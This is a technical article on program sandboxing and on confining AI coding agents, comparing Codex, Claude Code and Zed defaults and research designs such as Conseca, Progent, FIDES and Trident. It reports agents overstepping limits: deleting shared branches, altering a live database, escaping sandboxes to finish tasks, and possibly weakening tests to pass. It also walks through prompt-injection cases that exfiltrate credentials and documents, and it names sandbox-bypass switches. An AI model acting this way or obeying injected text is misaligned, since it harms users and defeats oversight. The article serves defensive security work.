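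None of the seven rearranged the program to open its files and connections before the main loop, though doing so would have allowed a stricter filter. P2 had about half an hour left but preferred to tidy the code, and said that a developer who wants maximum security should design the program for it from the start. Some said their ideal tool would use broader categories than system calls, and P6 wanted to keep each rule next to the function that needs it.

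Alhindi and Hallett's trial shows that people with relevant experience can make serious mistakes in a program of only 115 lines, and that a filter can seem to work despite them. They call their sample tiny and don't claim that the results generalise. All seven participants were men, worked on an artificial program, and knew that researchers were watching. Nobody did the same task with pledge or Landlock, so the trial can't show that seccomp is harder to use than the alternatives.

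### Testing what rarely happens

The first test should attempt something forbidden, as P1, P2 and P7 did. When P2 made the program write an overlong message, the write succeeded because P2 had written the filter but forgotten to call the function that installs it. Ordinary tests would never have found this mistake, since a program with no limit passes all of them.

The developer should then run the program's less common paths under the limit. For the watchdog, that means filling the log, making it unreadable, disconnecting the network, sending both signals and stopping the program. P1's nine calls don't seem to include the call a process makes when it returns from a signal handler, so a harmless signal from the user would probably kill the program.

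A few system calls don't correspond to anything in the source code. P7's program died once because of `restart_syscall`, which the kernel uses to resume an interrupted wait, for example after a user pauses a program and continues it. P7 couldn't reproduce the failure.

Error messages need their own test because the code that reports failures often makes calls that the program otherwise never makes. On Linux, a program's first printed message can cause the C library to look up details of the output file. This lookup causes no trouble if the program prints something during set-up, before the limit applies. In a quieter mode, the first message may be an error report after the limit has taken effect, and the kernel may kill the program before the message appears.

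Library updates can also break a working filter. Programs call functions in the C library, which translates them into system calls, and a new version may translate them differently. For example, a call to `open` may become the system call `openat`. P3 tried to prepare for this by allowing several variants of each call, which made the filter longer and somewhat more permissive. Building a fixed copy of the library into the program avoids unexpected changes, but the developer then has to rebuild the program whenever the library gets a security fix. *DevSecFlops* (2025), a survey of sandboxing tools, examined OpenSSH's change history and found that its seccomp code needed considerable maintenance. The practical answer is to repeat the tests under the filter after every library update and on every type of processor the program supports.

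A kernel update can loosen a limit. Landlock's TCP rules at first mistakenly blocked related protocols such as Multipath TCP as well. Landlock's fifth newsletter describes a fix that restricted the rules to TCP itself. A developer who tested Multipath TCP before the fix would have found it blocked, but an intruder could use it afterwards. Regular tests should therefore also include attempts at forbidden actions.

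#### Reading the violations

During development, the kernel can log violations without blocking them, much as a website can run a Content Security Policy in report-only mode. Seccomp and SysComb both offer this, which lets the developer collect the missing calls in one run instead of restarting the program after each failure. But the kernel doesn't enforce anything in this mode, so the developer has to switch it off before release.

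Since Linux 6.15, Landlock can record blocked actions in the system's audit log. Each entry identifies the policy, the missing permission and the file or other object involved. The newsletter advises developers to run their sandboxed programs on such a kernel, review the log and update the policy if any entries appear. But developers should find out why the program attempted a blocked action before adding the permission for it.

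OpenSSH's developers nearly discovered CVE-2024-6387 in this way. In 2021 they found that the alarm handler was violating the sandbox in the unprivileged process by trying to log a message, and one of them wondered why this hadn't happened before. They stopped the handler from logging in that process but left the privileged one unchanged. Solar Designer thinks the 2020 change that reintroduced the old flaw also caused these violations. If so, they were a symptom of a bug that remained exploitable in the privileged process for another three years.

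### When the kernel can't enforce the whole policy

To find out which controls a kernel supports, a program can ask for Landlock's version number before it builds its policy. For the decompressor described earlier, the check begins like this:

```c
int version = landlock_create_ruleset(NULL, 0,
                        LANDLOCK_CREATE_RULESET_VERSION);
if (version < 4)
    limits.handled_access_net = 0;
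if (version < 6)
    limits.scoped = 0;
```

Version 4 introduced network rules, and version 6, in Linux 6.12, introduced the limits on signals and local sockets. The code removes whatever the kernel doesn't support and enforces the rest. A complete program also has to remove individual file and network permissions that were added later and handle a negative result, which means Landlock isn't available. Without these checks, an older kernel would reject the entire ruleset.

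This approach is called best effort, and Landlock's libraries for Rust and Go can apply it automatically. GNOME's file indexer, `tracker-extract`, had compatibility problems when its developers added Landlock. According to the newsletter, such a library would have prevented them.

The same program can be much less protected on one machine than on another. With a recent kernel, the decompressor can write only to its output directory and can't use the network. With Landlock ABI versions 1 to 3, the file limits still apply, but the decompressor can use the network. On a kernel without Landlock, it has no limits, and Ana won't notice any difference unless the program prints a warning.

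A program fails open if it carries on without its protection, and fails closed if it refuses to run. Failing open is reasonable for most desktop tools, because people used them before they had any limits, and someone whose tool refuses to start will probably install an older version or a different program.

A program that can't apply its limit should refuse to start if somebody has accepted a risk because of that limit. Suppose a company lets its mail server automatically unpack every attachment only because the decompressor is confined. If the server's kernel can't confine the decompressor, the company would be better off leaving attachments packed until someone fixes the problem.

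The developer can also make some limits mandatory and others optional. In the mail server, the decompressor's file limit should be mandatory, because without it an intruder could read or overwrite other people's messages. The network limit matters less as long as the file limit works, because an intruder who can read only the archive has little to steal. The intruder could still attack other machines from the server. The program could start without the network limit, provided it logs the limit's absence where an administrator will see it.

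Best effort should apply only to features the kernel lacks. Any other error, such as the one OpenBSD now returns for "tmppath", probably means the policy is wrong, so the program should stop.

### How many programs limit themselves

Very few programs use these mechanisms directly. In their 2024 survey, Alhindi and Hallett searched the C and C++ source code of four operating systems' packages for calls to seccomp, Landlock, pledge, unveil and Capsicum. They collected the data between April and August 2023.

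| System | Packages that limit themselves | Packages that depend on one that does | Limited processes just after start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debian 11 | 406 of 59,893 (0.68%) | 17% | 5 of 120 |
| Fedora 37 | 396 of 63,706 (0.62%) | 37% | 16 of 137 |
| OpenBSD 7.3 | 114 of 7,700 (1.48%) | 25% | 33 of 36 |
| FreeBSD 13.2 | 43 of 30,763 (0.14%) | 45% | 3 of 47 |

The paper's text puts the share below 1% on every system, but its figures for OpenBSD are higher. The share across all four systems is about 0.6%. The count could be too high or too low. It includes 97 packages of Firefox on Debian, mostly translations, and it misses programs in other programming languages that don't go through a C library. Some packages contain only documentation, so they have nothing to limit.

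The dependence figures are a weaker measure of protection. A large program counts as dependent if it relies on OpenSSH for one minor feature, even if the rest of it has no limits. For OpenBSD, the last column is more informative because the package count leaves out software that comes with the system. OpenBSD's developers have limited nearly everything that runs when the machine starts, but most of the outside packages they distribute have no limits.

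Alhindi and Hallett suggest that developers are put off by the work involved. To limit a program, they need to know which files and system calls it uses, which is hard for a large program, and they may have to split it into several processes. When the kernel kills a program for breaking a rule, finding out which rule can take a while. The mechanisms also differ between systems, so a developer may have to repeat the work for each one. The developer of `gmid` wrote 549 lines for seccomp, 96 for pledge and unveil, and 28 for Capsicum.

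Complexity can't be the whole explanation, because adoption is also low on OpenBSD, where the mechanisms are simple. Among the few packages that use seccomp, about four in five check the arguments of system calls, which only one of the seven developers in the trial did. These packages include large projects such as Firefox and the virtual-machine software QEMU, whose developers probably have more time and expertise for security work. Other developers copy filters from existing projects. The developers of Flatpak, which distributes Linux applications, took a list of dangerous calls from another project, which had itself drawn on a third. Alhindi and Hallett found no faults in the copied filters, but a copied list may not fit the new program.

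DevSecFlops, published a year later, reuses the survey's package data. It describes pledge as a massive success in open-source software and reports that seccomp's documentation is about seven times as long as that of the OpenBSD and FreeBSD mechanisms.

Landlock's use has grown the most since the survey, which found it only in tests and sample code. By 2025 its users included GNOME's file indexer, the job scheduler Nomad, and Unblob, a tool for unpacking files. Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9.6 enabled Landlock by default. These additions wouldn't noticeably change the survey's percentages, but developers can now rely on Landlock on more machines.

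### A checklist for the developer

The checks below follow the order of the work. The symptoms in the first four rows appear in the code or in a trace, and the others appear when the program runs.

| Step | Mistake | Visible symptom |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Divide the program | The privileged process does work that the confined one could do | The privileged process parses data that came from strangers |
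| 2. Choose the moment | The limit starts too early | The policy allows calls that only set-up makes, such as opening a listening port |
| 3. Choose the moment | The limit starts too late | A trace shows the program reading network data or a user's file before it applies the limit |
| 4. Write the policy | The developer copies a whole trace | The policy allows `execve`, although the program never starts another one |
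| 5. Install the limit | The program never installs it, or ignores an error when it tries | A deliberately forbidden action succeeds |
| 6. Run it for long enough | The trace or test was too short | The program works at first and dies at a later event, such as the first log rotation |
| 7. Make it fail | The policy leaves out calls for reporting errors and exiting | The kernel kills the program when it should have printed an error and stopped |
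| 8. Update the system | The C library now makes different system calls | A program that worked before the update dies after it, with no change to its own code |
| 9. Read the log | The developer silences a violation without finding its cause | The violations began after a change that should not have affected permissions |
| 10. Try an older kernel | The program fails open without a warning | The forbidden action from step 5 succeeds there, and the log doesn't mention a missing limit |

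## Limiting the commands an AI agent generates

The developer of a decompressor or a web server can work out in advance what the program will need by reading its code or recording what it does. Nobody can do this for a coding agent, because it chooses each command after reading the output of the previous one. To fix a bug, it may search the project, run a test, install a package, or write and run a short script. A list of allowed system calls broad enough to cover all of this would forbid very little.

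Makers of coding agents therefore put most of their effort into limiting what a command can access. The agent can run almost any program, but each program can write only to certain directories and connect only to certain hosts.

### The harness limits the model

A coding agent's harness works in rounds. OpenAI, which makes the coding agent Codex, calls this cycle the agent loop. In each round, the harness sends the model the user's request and a record of what has happened since. The model replies with an answer or a proposed command. If it proposes a command, the harness runs it and adds the output to the record, so the model never makes a system call itself.

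A company that builds a sandbox into its own agent is limiting its own product, so "self-binding" still fits the product as a whole. Within the product, though, the harness limits the model but not itself. Agent Safehouse's *OpenAI Codex CLI* (2026), an analysis of the source code, found that Codex's main process runs without a sandbox and confines only the commands it runs for the model. The main process has to store the user's login details and contact OpenAI's servers, but the model's commands don't need to do either.

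The limit has to withstand an overeager agent as well as prompt injection. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists examples of overeagerness from its coding agent, Claude Code, which deleted branches on a shared server after misreading an instruction and tried to alter the structure of a live database. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, Claude models have also escaped a sandbox to finish a task.

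Unlike pledge, these sandboxes let an unconfined command follow a confined one. The kernel's limit on each process is usually permanent, but every command runs in a new process, and the harness chooses the limit for each. Anything that can influence that choice, whether the user, a settings file or the model, can therefore lift the limit for later commands.

### One command in Codex

Suppose a user asks Codex on a Mac to fix a failing test, and the model proposes `pytest tests/test_prices.py`, which runs the tests in one file. The harness first checks its approval policy, which determines when commands need the user's approval. By default, commands that run inside the sandbox don't need it.

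Next, the harness selects a sandbox policy, normally `workspace-write`, and translates it into rules for Seatbelt, the sandbox built into macOS. Agent Safehouse describes these rules as denying everything by default, then allowing writes to the project and temporary directories. On Linux, Codex normally uses seccomp with bubblewrap, a tool that gives a process its own restricted view of the file system. The harness then starts `pytest` under the rules. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that any program `pytest` starts inherits them.

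If one of the tests tries to download sample data, the operating system refuses the connection and `pytest` reports an error. The harness has to estimate whether the sandbox caused the failure, because an ordinary network fault can look similar. After reading the result, the model may find another way, such as using data already in the project, or ask to run the command with network access. By default the user decides whether to allow this, but the user can also hand these decisions to a second model, which Codex calls Auto-review. If the reviewer refuses, it gives the first model a reason so that the first model can try something safer.

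Claude Code treats refusals similarly. In its auto mode, a second model checks proposed actions, and a refusal comes with an instruction to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. Nothing enforces that instruction, but the harness does limit repeated attempts. After three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, it turns to the user, or ends the session if no user is present.

### Defaults in three products

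The table compares Codex and Claude Code with Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent. The Codex settings come from OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and describe the version that runs on the user's machine. The Claude Code settings come from Anthropic's documentation of October 2026, and the Zed settings come from Zed's own description.

| | Codex | Claude Code | Zed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sandbox on by default? | Yes | No | Yes |
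| Where can a sandboxed command write? | The project and temporary directories | The project, a temporary directory and any directories the user adds | The project |
| What stays protected inside the project? | `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` | Claude Code's settings, shell start-up files and parts of `.git` | `.git` |
| Which hosts can it reach? | None | None until someone approves them | None |
| Who can make an exception? | The user, or a reviewing model if the user turns it on | The user or a reviewing model, depending on the mode | The user, but never for `.git` |

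The protected files matter because software outside the sandbox acts on them. The `.git` directory, for example, can contain hooks, which are scripts that `git` runs automatically. Without this protection, an agent in the sandbox could write a hook that `git` later runs outside it with all the user's rights.

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, but most users still have some check on the agent's actions. Since August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have started in auto mode, which checks each action. With the sandbox off, no kernel limit backs up that check. Anthropic describes auto mode as one layer inside a sandbox, "not a substitute for one", so a careful user should switch the sandbox on as well.

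Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the processes they start. The built-in tools for reading and editing files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules, so a sandbox rule that hides a file from shell commands doesn't hide it from the reading tool. Tool servers on the user's machine run with the user's full access. To put everything behind one boundary, the user has to run all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine.

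The products also differ in what they do when they can't enforce the limit. If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox unless someone has set `failIfUnavailable`. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, Codex refuses to run a command if the operating system can't enforce the user's permission profile. Refusing is the better choice for an agent that works unattended.

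OpenAI's cloud version of Codex comes closest to having the separate set-up and working phases of an ordinary program. Its set-up phase downloads the software the project needs and can use secrets such as access keys. The system then removes the secrets, and the agent starts work with no internet access unless the user has enabled it.

### Switches that lift the limit

Codex has a flag whose name makes its effect clear, `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`, with the shorter alias `--yolo`. Other settings that weaken the sandbox are easier to overlook. In Claude Code, a rule that approves all commands beginning with `curl`, a download tool, also lets Claude rerun a blocked `curl` command outside the sandbox without asking. If the user has turned off permission prompts altogether, the sandbox stops very little even when it is on, because Claude can rerun any blocked command outside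 it without asking, and sandboxed commands can reach hosts that nobody approved.

A user can close the first route by setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false, which makes the harness ignore the model's requests to leave the sandbox. The `strictAllowlist` setting blocks every host the user hasn't listed in advance.

Administrators can enforce some of these choices. At OpenAI, a requirements file that employees can't override allows only the read-only and `workspace-write` modes (OpenAI 2026). Anthropic offers similar managed settings, but a developer can still exempt particular commands from the sandbox in a personal settings file, and Anthropic gives administrators no way to lock that list.

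Settings files inside a project are the least trustworthy, since a stranger may have written them. Claude Code ignores project settings that would switch off file protection, but they can still exempt commands from the sandbox unless an administrator or the user has locked it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws in which Claude Code acted on files in a newly opened project before asking the user whether to trust the project. Anthropic fixed them by making the harness wait for the answer, which applies to the harness the old rule that a limit must be in place before untrusted input arrives.

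### Approval fatigue

Claude Code originally had no sandbox and asked before it ran commands or changed files. Within weeks, Anthropic saw signs of approval fatigue, in which people who receive many requests stop reading them. In May 2026 the company reported that users approved about 93% of prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, which suggests that they read plans much more carefully than commands.

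Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work without knowing which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

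The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people at work may do better than 13.6%. Anthropic also has an interest in the result. The decline during a session is stronger evidence of fatigue, since all the testers worked under the same artificial conditions.

Constant prompts also lead people to remove the limit. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that skips permission prompts. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff had allowed every command beginning with `python` to run outside the sandbox. A Python script can delete files or start other programs, so this rule allows nearly everything. One settings file gave Codex standing permission to start a second copy of itself with `--yolo`.

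An agent in a sandbox asks for permission less often because the user has already accepted whatever happens inside it. Anthropic measured 84% fewer permission prompts after it introduced a sandbox. Cursor, which makes a code editor with an agent, reported that sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, and that the remaining requests were mostly for internet access. The two companies counted different things in different products, so the figures don't show which sandbox is better.

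Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from Codex's use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user, but Auto-review approved 713 and refused seven. After the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue four times and stopped to ask three times. The researchers report about 200 times fewer stops than with manual approval. The sandbox was on in both conditions, so the reduction is due to the reviewer alone.

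A reviewing model still makes mistakes. Auto-review refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions, but testers found ways to mislead it. It also does not review what happens inside the sandbox. An early version of Claude Code's auto mode missed 17% of 52 real cases, usually because it identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. Anthropic still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to live systems.

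The reviewer's workload also depends on how well the sandbox suits the agent's task. OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises users who see many routine requests to adjust the sandbox's boundary first, for example by adding a scratch directory where commands may write. This seems right, since an exact rule about one directory is easier to check than a model's judgement of hundreds of requests.

### A virtual machine for people who don't read commands

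Developers can understand a permission prompt if they read it, but users of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, often can't tell whether a shell command is dangerous. Anthropic therefore runs the agent's commands in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel. The virtual machine contains the folder the user has chosen and little else from the real computer, and the user's login credentials stay outside it.

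In the first version, the harness also ran inside the virtual machine. Nothing outside the virtual machine had the authority to allow a command to run outside it, so the limit was much firmer than the one in Claude Code. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, the user had no working agent. Anthropic therefore moved the agent loop out of the virtual machine and left the commands inside. Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal because the virtual machine still confines the code.

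Another drawback of the isolation was that the software many companies install to watch their computers for attacks couldn't see into the virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

Anthropic's main advice is to contain an agent through its environment before trying to influence the model's behaviour. It also warns against home-made components. In its products, the established sandboxes and virtual machines held, while the parts it built around them failed. A developer should write as little of the enforcer as possible and focus most of the testing on the part they do write.

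### Secrets, services and files that run later

A sandbox can work exactly as designed and still permit serious harm. Research in 2026 found such gaps in several products.

The first concern is that Claude Code's sandbox limits writing much more than reading, so by default a command can read almost any file on the computer, including files that hold passwords and access keys. Anthropic supplies no built-in list of such files, so the user has to name the ones to block. In an internal test in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt with a hidden request to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. Because the request came from the user, checking whether Claude was following the user's wishes would not have caught it. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and the network would have prevented the leak.

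The safest remedy is to keep the secret out of the sandbox. Claude Code can give commands a placeholder instead of an access key. A proxy, a program outside the sandbox that relays network requests, inserts the real key when a request goes to a host the user has approved for that key. An intruder who copies the placeholder gains nothing. The agent can still misuse the key on the approved host, so the key should grant few permissions.

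Data can leak through an approved host even without stolen keys. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's own servers, so its policy allowed them. An outsider showed that a malicious file could make Claude upload a user's documents to someone else's account there. The proxy had checked only the request's destination. It now also checks that the request belongs to the current session. Anthropic concluded that allowing a host means allowing everything the host can do. A policy that permits `github.com` so that an agent can download a library may also let it publish the user's code.

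Files that trusted software later runs are harder to deal with. OpenAI warns that scripts, build steps and shell start-up files written inside the sandbox may later run outside it. A harness can protect `.git` and its own settings from the agent, but not the source code, because the agent's job is to change it. When the developer next starts the program, the agent's changes run with the developer's permissions.

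### A policy for fixing a failing test

Suppose that Ana has a small online shop written in Python, and a test of its discount calculation fails. The code is in `src`, the tests are in `tests`, and a file named `.env` holds the key to her payment service. She has already installed the libraries in the project's folder. In Codex's permission profiles, a feature still in beta, she could write:

```toml
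default_permissions = "fix-test"
approval_policy = "never"
web_search = "disabled"

[permissions.fix-test.filesystem]
":minimal" = "read"
":tmpdir" = "write"

[permissions.fix-test.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
"." = "read"
"src" = "write"
".env" = "deny"

[permissions.fix-test.network]
enabled = false
```

Here `:workspace_roots` stands for the project's folder and `:minimal` for the system files that common tools need.

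| Rule | Reason |
|---|---|
| Read system files | Python and the test runner can't start without them |
| Write to the temporary directory | Tests often create short-lived files |
| Read the project | The agent needs the code, the test and the libraries |
| Write to `src` | The agent has to correct the calculation |
| No writing to `tests` | The agent could otherwise make the test pass by weakening it |
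| No writing elsewhere in the project | The task doesn't require changes to libraries, build scripts or `.git` |
| No access to `.env` | A discount calculation doesn't need the payment key |
| No network for commands | The libraries are already there |
| No web search | Search is a separate tool that the network rule doesn't cover, and web pages may contain prompt injections |
| No requests for approval | The task needs no exceptions, so Ana can't grant one by mistake |

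This is much narrower than the default, which would let the agent edit the test and ask for network access, and it will sometimes be too narrow. If the test is wrong, the agent can only report that, and Ana has to decide whether to make `tests` writable. If a library is missing, she should install it before restarting the agent, just as the cloud version of Codex separates set-up from work. She should also disconnect any tool servers, which have their own controls, and keep the payment key out of environment variables that commands can read.

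Ana can test the policy before relying on it. On Linux, she can run `codex sandbox linux --permissions-profile fix-test cat .env`, which tries to print the secret file under the new limits and should fail. She should also try to change a file in `tests` and to connect to a website.

The harness sends the model whatever it reads, so the policy doesn't keep Ana's code private from OpenAI. The policy also doesn't ensure that the repair is correct. The agent could write code that recognises the test's numbers and returns the expected answers, or a prompt injection in one of the libraries could lead it to add something malicious to `src`. Such code can't reach the payment key or the network inside the sandbox, but it can when Ana next runs the shop normally, so she should read the changes before then.

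## Having a model write the limits for its own task

Ana wrote about fifteen lines of policy by hand for one bug fix. An assistant that handles email, calendars and payments may get dozens of different requests a day, and few users would write a policy for each. A single policy broad enough for every request would be a weak limit, because it would let the assistant send email even when the user only wanted a summary of the inbox.

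A model can write the policy instead. Before the agent opens any email or web page, the model reads the user's request and lists the actions the task needs. The harness then uses ordinary code to check each proposed action against that list. This recreates the set-up and working phases of an ordinary program, because the limit is in place before untrusted input arrives. The same model can write the policy and later do the task, as long as it writes the policy in a separate conversation that contains nothing from an attacker.

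### A policy for each request

Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, describe such a system, which they built at Google and named Conseca. Its policy writer receives the request, the documentation for the agent's tools, and context that the developer trusts, such as the date, email addresses and file names. For a request to answer urgent work email, it produced rules that amount to this:

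```text
send_email      allow if the sender contains "alice",
                the recipient contains "@work.com"
                and the subject contains "urgent"
delete_email    never allow
```

The model also gives a reason for each rule in plain English, so that a person can check whether the two match. Here they don't quite match, because the stated reason is that recipients must be colleagues, but the rule would accept any address containing "@work.com", such as `eve@work.com.example.net`. Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest that a simpler policy language could replace such text patterns.

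In a test on 20 office tasks, the agent completed an average of 14 with no policy and 12 with Conseca. A fixed policy that blocked every change to files or mail completed none. The test also included a planted email asking the reader to forward all messages about urgent security problems. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort the mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails.

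That exception shows the method's main weakness. If a user asks the agent to do whatever an email says, the policy writer can't determine which actions to allow, because it must not read the email. Even the trusted context needs care, since it may include file names or email addresses chosen by a stranger. Conseca also checks each action separately, so it can't stop a flood of individually harmless messages. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that the design assumes the policy writer is safe, and that a compromised planner can search for harmful actions that the policy happens to allow.

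### Narrowing and widening

A policy written before the agent has read anything may turn out too narrow. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, therefore let a model revise the policy during the task. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ narrows P if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that P also allowed every call that P′ allows. Any other change widens the policy. Progent's rules are simple conditions on tool names and arguments, so a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, can compare the two policies. The harness applies a narrower policy automatically but needs approval for a wider one, whereas pledge never allows widening.

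Suppose a user asks the agent to work through Alice's to-do email. The first policy allows the agent only to find that email. Alice wants a summary of the user's recent mail posted to Slack, so the model proposes adding permission to read mail and post messages. This widens the policy, so the user must approve it. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model restricts posts to that name, which takes effect immediately because it narrows the policy. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If this fools the model into requesting permission to send email, the solver detects that the request would widen the policy, and the user can refuse it.

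On AgentDojo, a collection of 97 everyday tasks with prompt injections, Progent reduced the attackers' success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. The researchers approved every widening automatically, so this result reflects the judgement of the model writing the policies more than the solver's check. The initial policy alone reduced the rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each widening, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the updates widened the policy, so a reviewer would have had little to do.

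The model that writes the updates has to read tool results, which may contain an attacker's text. Progent guarantees that someone approves each new permission, but that person may still make the wrong decision.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

In Conseca and Progent, the model that plans the agent's actions also reads untrusted text, so an injection can make it misuse anything the policy allows. CaMeL and FIDES prevent this by having one model plan without reading untrusted data and another read that data without having any tools. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), Simon Willison proposed this pattern in 2023.

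In CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, the planning model turns the user's request into a program before any of the data is read. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), the model writes this program in a restricted form of Python, and the harness checks each tool call based on where its data came from. People, not the model, write the rules for those checks in advance.

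*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. If the agent combines a document open to Alice, Bob and Carol with one open to Bob, Carol and Dave, only Bob and Carol may read the result. People wrote FIDES's rules, which are variants of two basic ones. The agent may take a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced the decision, and it may send information only to people who are allowed to read it.

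FIDES stores untrusted results in variables, which the planner can use without reading them. To send a colleague a summary of three emails, the planner has an isolated model write the summary, then puts the variable that holds it in the message. If the planner reads a variable itself, all its later decisions count as untrusted, and it can no longer take consequential actions. FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. With GPT-4o, it also completed 8% more tasks on average than an ordinary planner under the same rules.

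The table compares these systems with Trident, a later design that combines a model-written policy with a planner that can't read untrusted text.

| System | Who writes the policy? | What does the writer read? | Can the policy widen during the task? | Does the planner read untrusted text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conseca | A model | The request, trusted context and tool documentation | No | Yes |
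| Progent | A model, sometimes with fixed rules from people | The request and tool descriptions, then tool results | Yes, with approval | Yes |
| CaMeL | People | Nothing from the task, because the rules already exist | No | No |
| FIDES | People | Nothing from the task, because the rules already exist | No | Only if it gives up consequential actions |
| Trident | An administrator sets the outer limit and a model narrows it | The request, the outer limit and tool definitions | Yes, but never past the outer limit | No |

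### Trident's three models

*Trident* (November 2026) addresses tasks that nobody can plan in full before reading the data. In its main example, a manager named Jane has forwarded a caterer's email about last week's team event, which contains an invoice and a few requests. The user asks the agent to take care of them, pay from the team's account and tell Jane when everything is done. The agent needs information from the email to know whom to pay, how much, and what else to do.

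An attacker has added two lines to the email. One is a notice that the caterer's bank details have changed, with a new account. The other is a request to send the list of attendees, with their dietary and access needs, to an outside address. An ordinary agent might follow both, since they look much like the caterer's real requests.

Trident divides the work among three models. The planner proposes actions without reading untrusted text, which is handled by a data model that has no tools. The policy model writes the limits for the task and reads neither the email nor the planner's proposals. If it could respond to the planner's requests for more power, an attacker who had influenced the planner could influence the policy too. A reference monitor written in ordinary code checks everything the three models produce.

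The limits have several layers. Before anyone uses the agent, an administrator writes a root policy, which neither the agent nor the user can change. In the example, it lets the agent email colleagues and the vendors' contacts on file, and make payments of up to $5,000 to any of three vendors on file. The policy model then uses the user's request to write a narrower task ceiling, which allows one payment and replies to Jane and one vendor contact. It also writes an initial policy that lets the agent read Jane's email and reply to her. The agent can't pay anyone yet because it hasn't identified the vendor that sent the invoice.

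The monitor uses a solver to check that each layer fits inside the next:

A(P0) ⊆ A(Pceil) ⊆ A(Proot)

Here P0 is the initial policy, Pceil the task ceiling and Proot the root policy. As in Progent, A(P) is a set of calls, so it doesn't record how often each call may occur. A policy that allows one payment to Panera has the same set as one that allows ten. The monitor therefore makes the same comparison for the sequences of calls that each policy allows. If a check fails, the monitor gives a counterexample to the policy model, which has a limited number of attempts to fix the policy.

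Trident allows the payment later through a template, which is a rule with a blank in it. The payment template permits one payment of at most $5,000 to an account that comes from a vendor record on file. The administrator writes the templates. The policy model can select one and tighten it, for instance to $2,500 if the user sets that limit, but it can't write or loosen one. Before the task starts, the monitor checks that the template stays within the task ceiling whichever vendor's account fills the blank. The agent can then gain a permission during the task without anyone writing a new rule after the email arrives. In Progent, a model writes such rules while reading the attacker's text.

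### Paying the caterer

When the planner requests the text of Jane's email, the monitor returns only a handle, a name that stands for the hidden text. The planner then sends the data model a form with fields for whether the email contains an invoice, which vendor on file sent it, how much the vendor is owed, and a suitable reply.

The planner may receive an answer only if the form limits it to a short, fixed list of values. It can therefore be told whether there is an invoice and which of the three vendors sent it, but it gets only handles for the amount and the reply. The monitor measures, in bits, how much information the planner receives. A yes-or-no answer counts as log2 2 = 1 bit, and a choice among three vendors counts as log2 3 ≈ 1.58 bits.

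The data model identifies the vendor as Panera. The planner looks up Panera in the company's records, and the monitor puts the account listed there into the payment template. The planner proposes paying that account the hidden amount. The monitor allows this because the account comes from a trusted record and the amount is below the cap. The payment uses up the template, and the agent can then write to the caterer and to Jane.

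Both of the attacker's lines fail. The new bank account appears only in the email, but the root policy requires an account from the vendor records. The address for the attendee list isn't on file either. The monitor refuses both actions without asking the user, so a tired user can't approve them by mistake.

If the caterer also charges a small damage fee, the second payment fits the root policy but exceeds the task ceiling. The monitor shows the user the exact payment, and the user can approve it once. The user can also ask for a new rule that covers the rest of the task. The policy model drafts the rule from the user's words, the monitor checks it against the root policy, and the user confirms it.

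An attacker could still inject text that makes the data model return the wrong vendor or an inflated amount, but no single payment can exceed $5,000 or go to anyone except the three vendors.

The monitor can also approve a call that exceeds the task ceiling without showing it to the user. It does this if the call fits the root policy and every argument comes from a trusted source. False answers could push the planner towards such a call, and then only the root policy would limit the damage. An administrator should therefore not write a permissive root policy and rely on the task ceiling to block whatever it lets through.

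### How far an attacker can steer the plan

Trident sets two budgets for each task, both in bits. The influence budget, β, covers the answers the planner sees. The feedback budget, σ, covers messages about whether a question or action succeeded, when hidden data could have affected the outcome. (Both letters had other meanings in earlier formulas.) When a budget runs out, the monitor withholds further information of that kind.

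Suppose that the user's request and decisions stay the same, along with the models' random choices. *Trident* proves that an attacker who varies the untrusted data can then produce at most

2^(β+σ)

different observable traces. A trace records what the planner proposed, how the monitor replied and which calls ran, but not the contents of hidden values.

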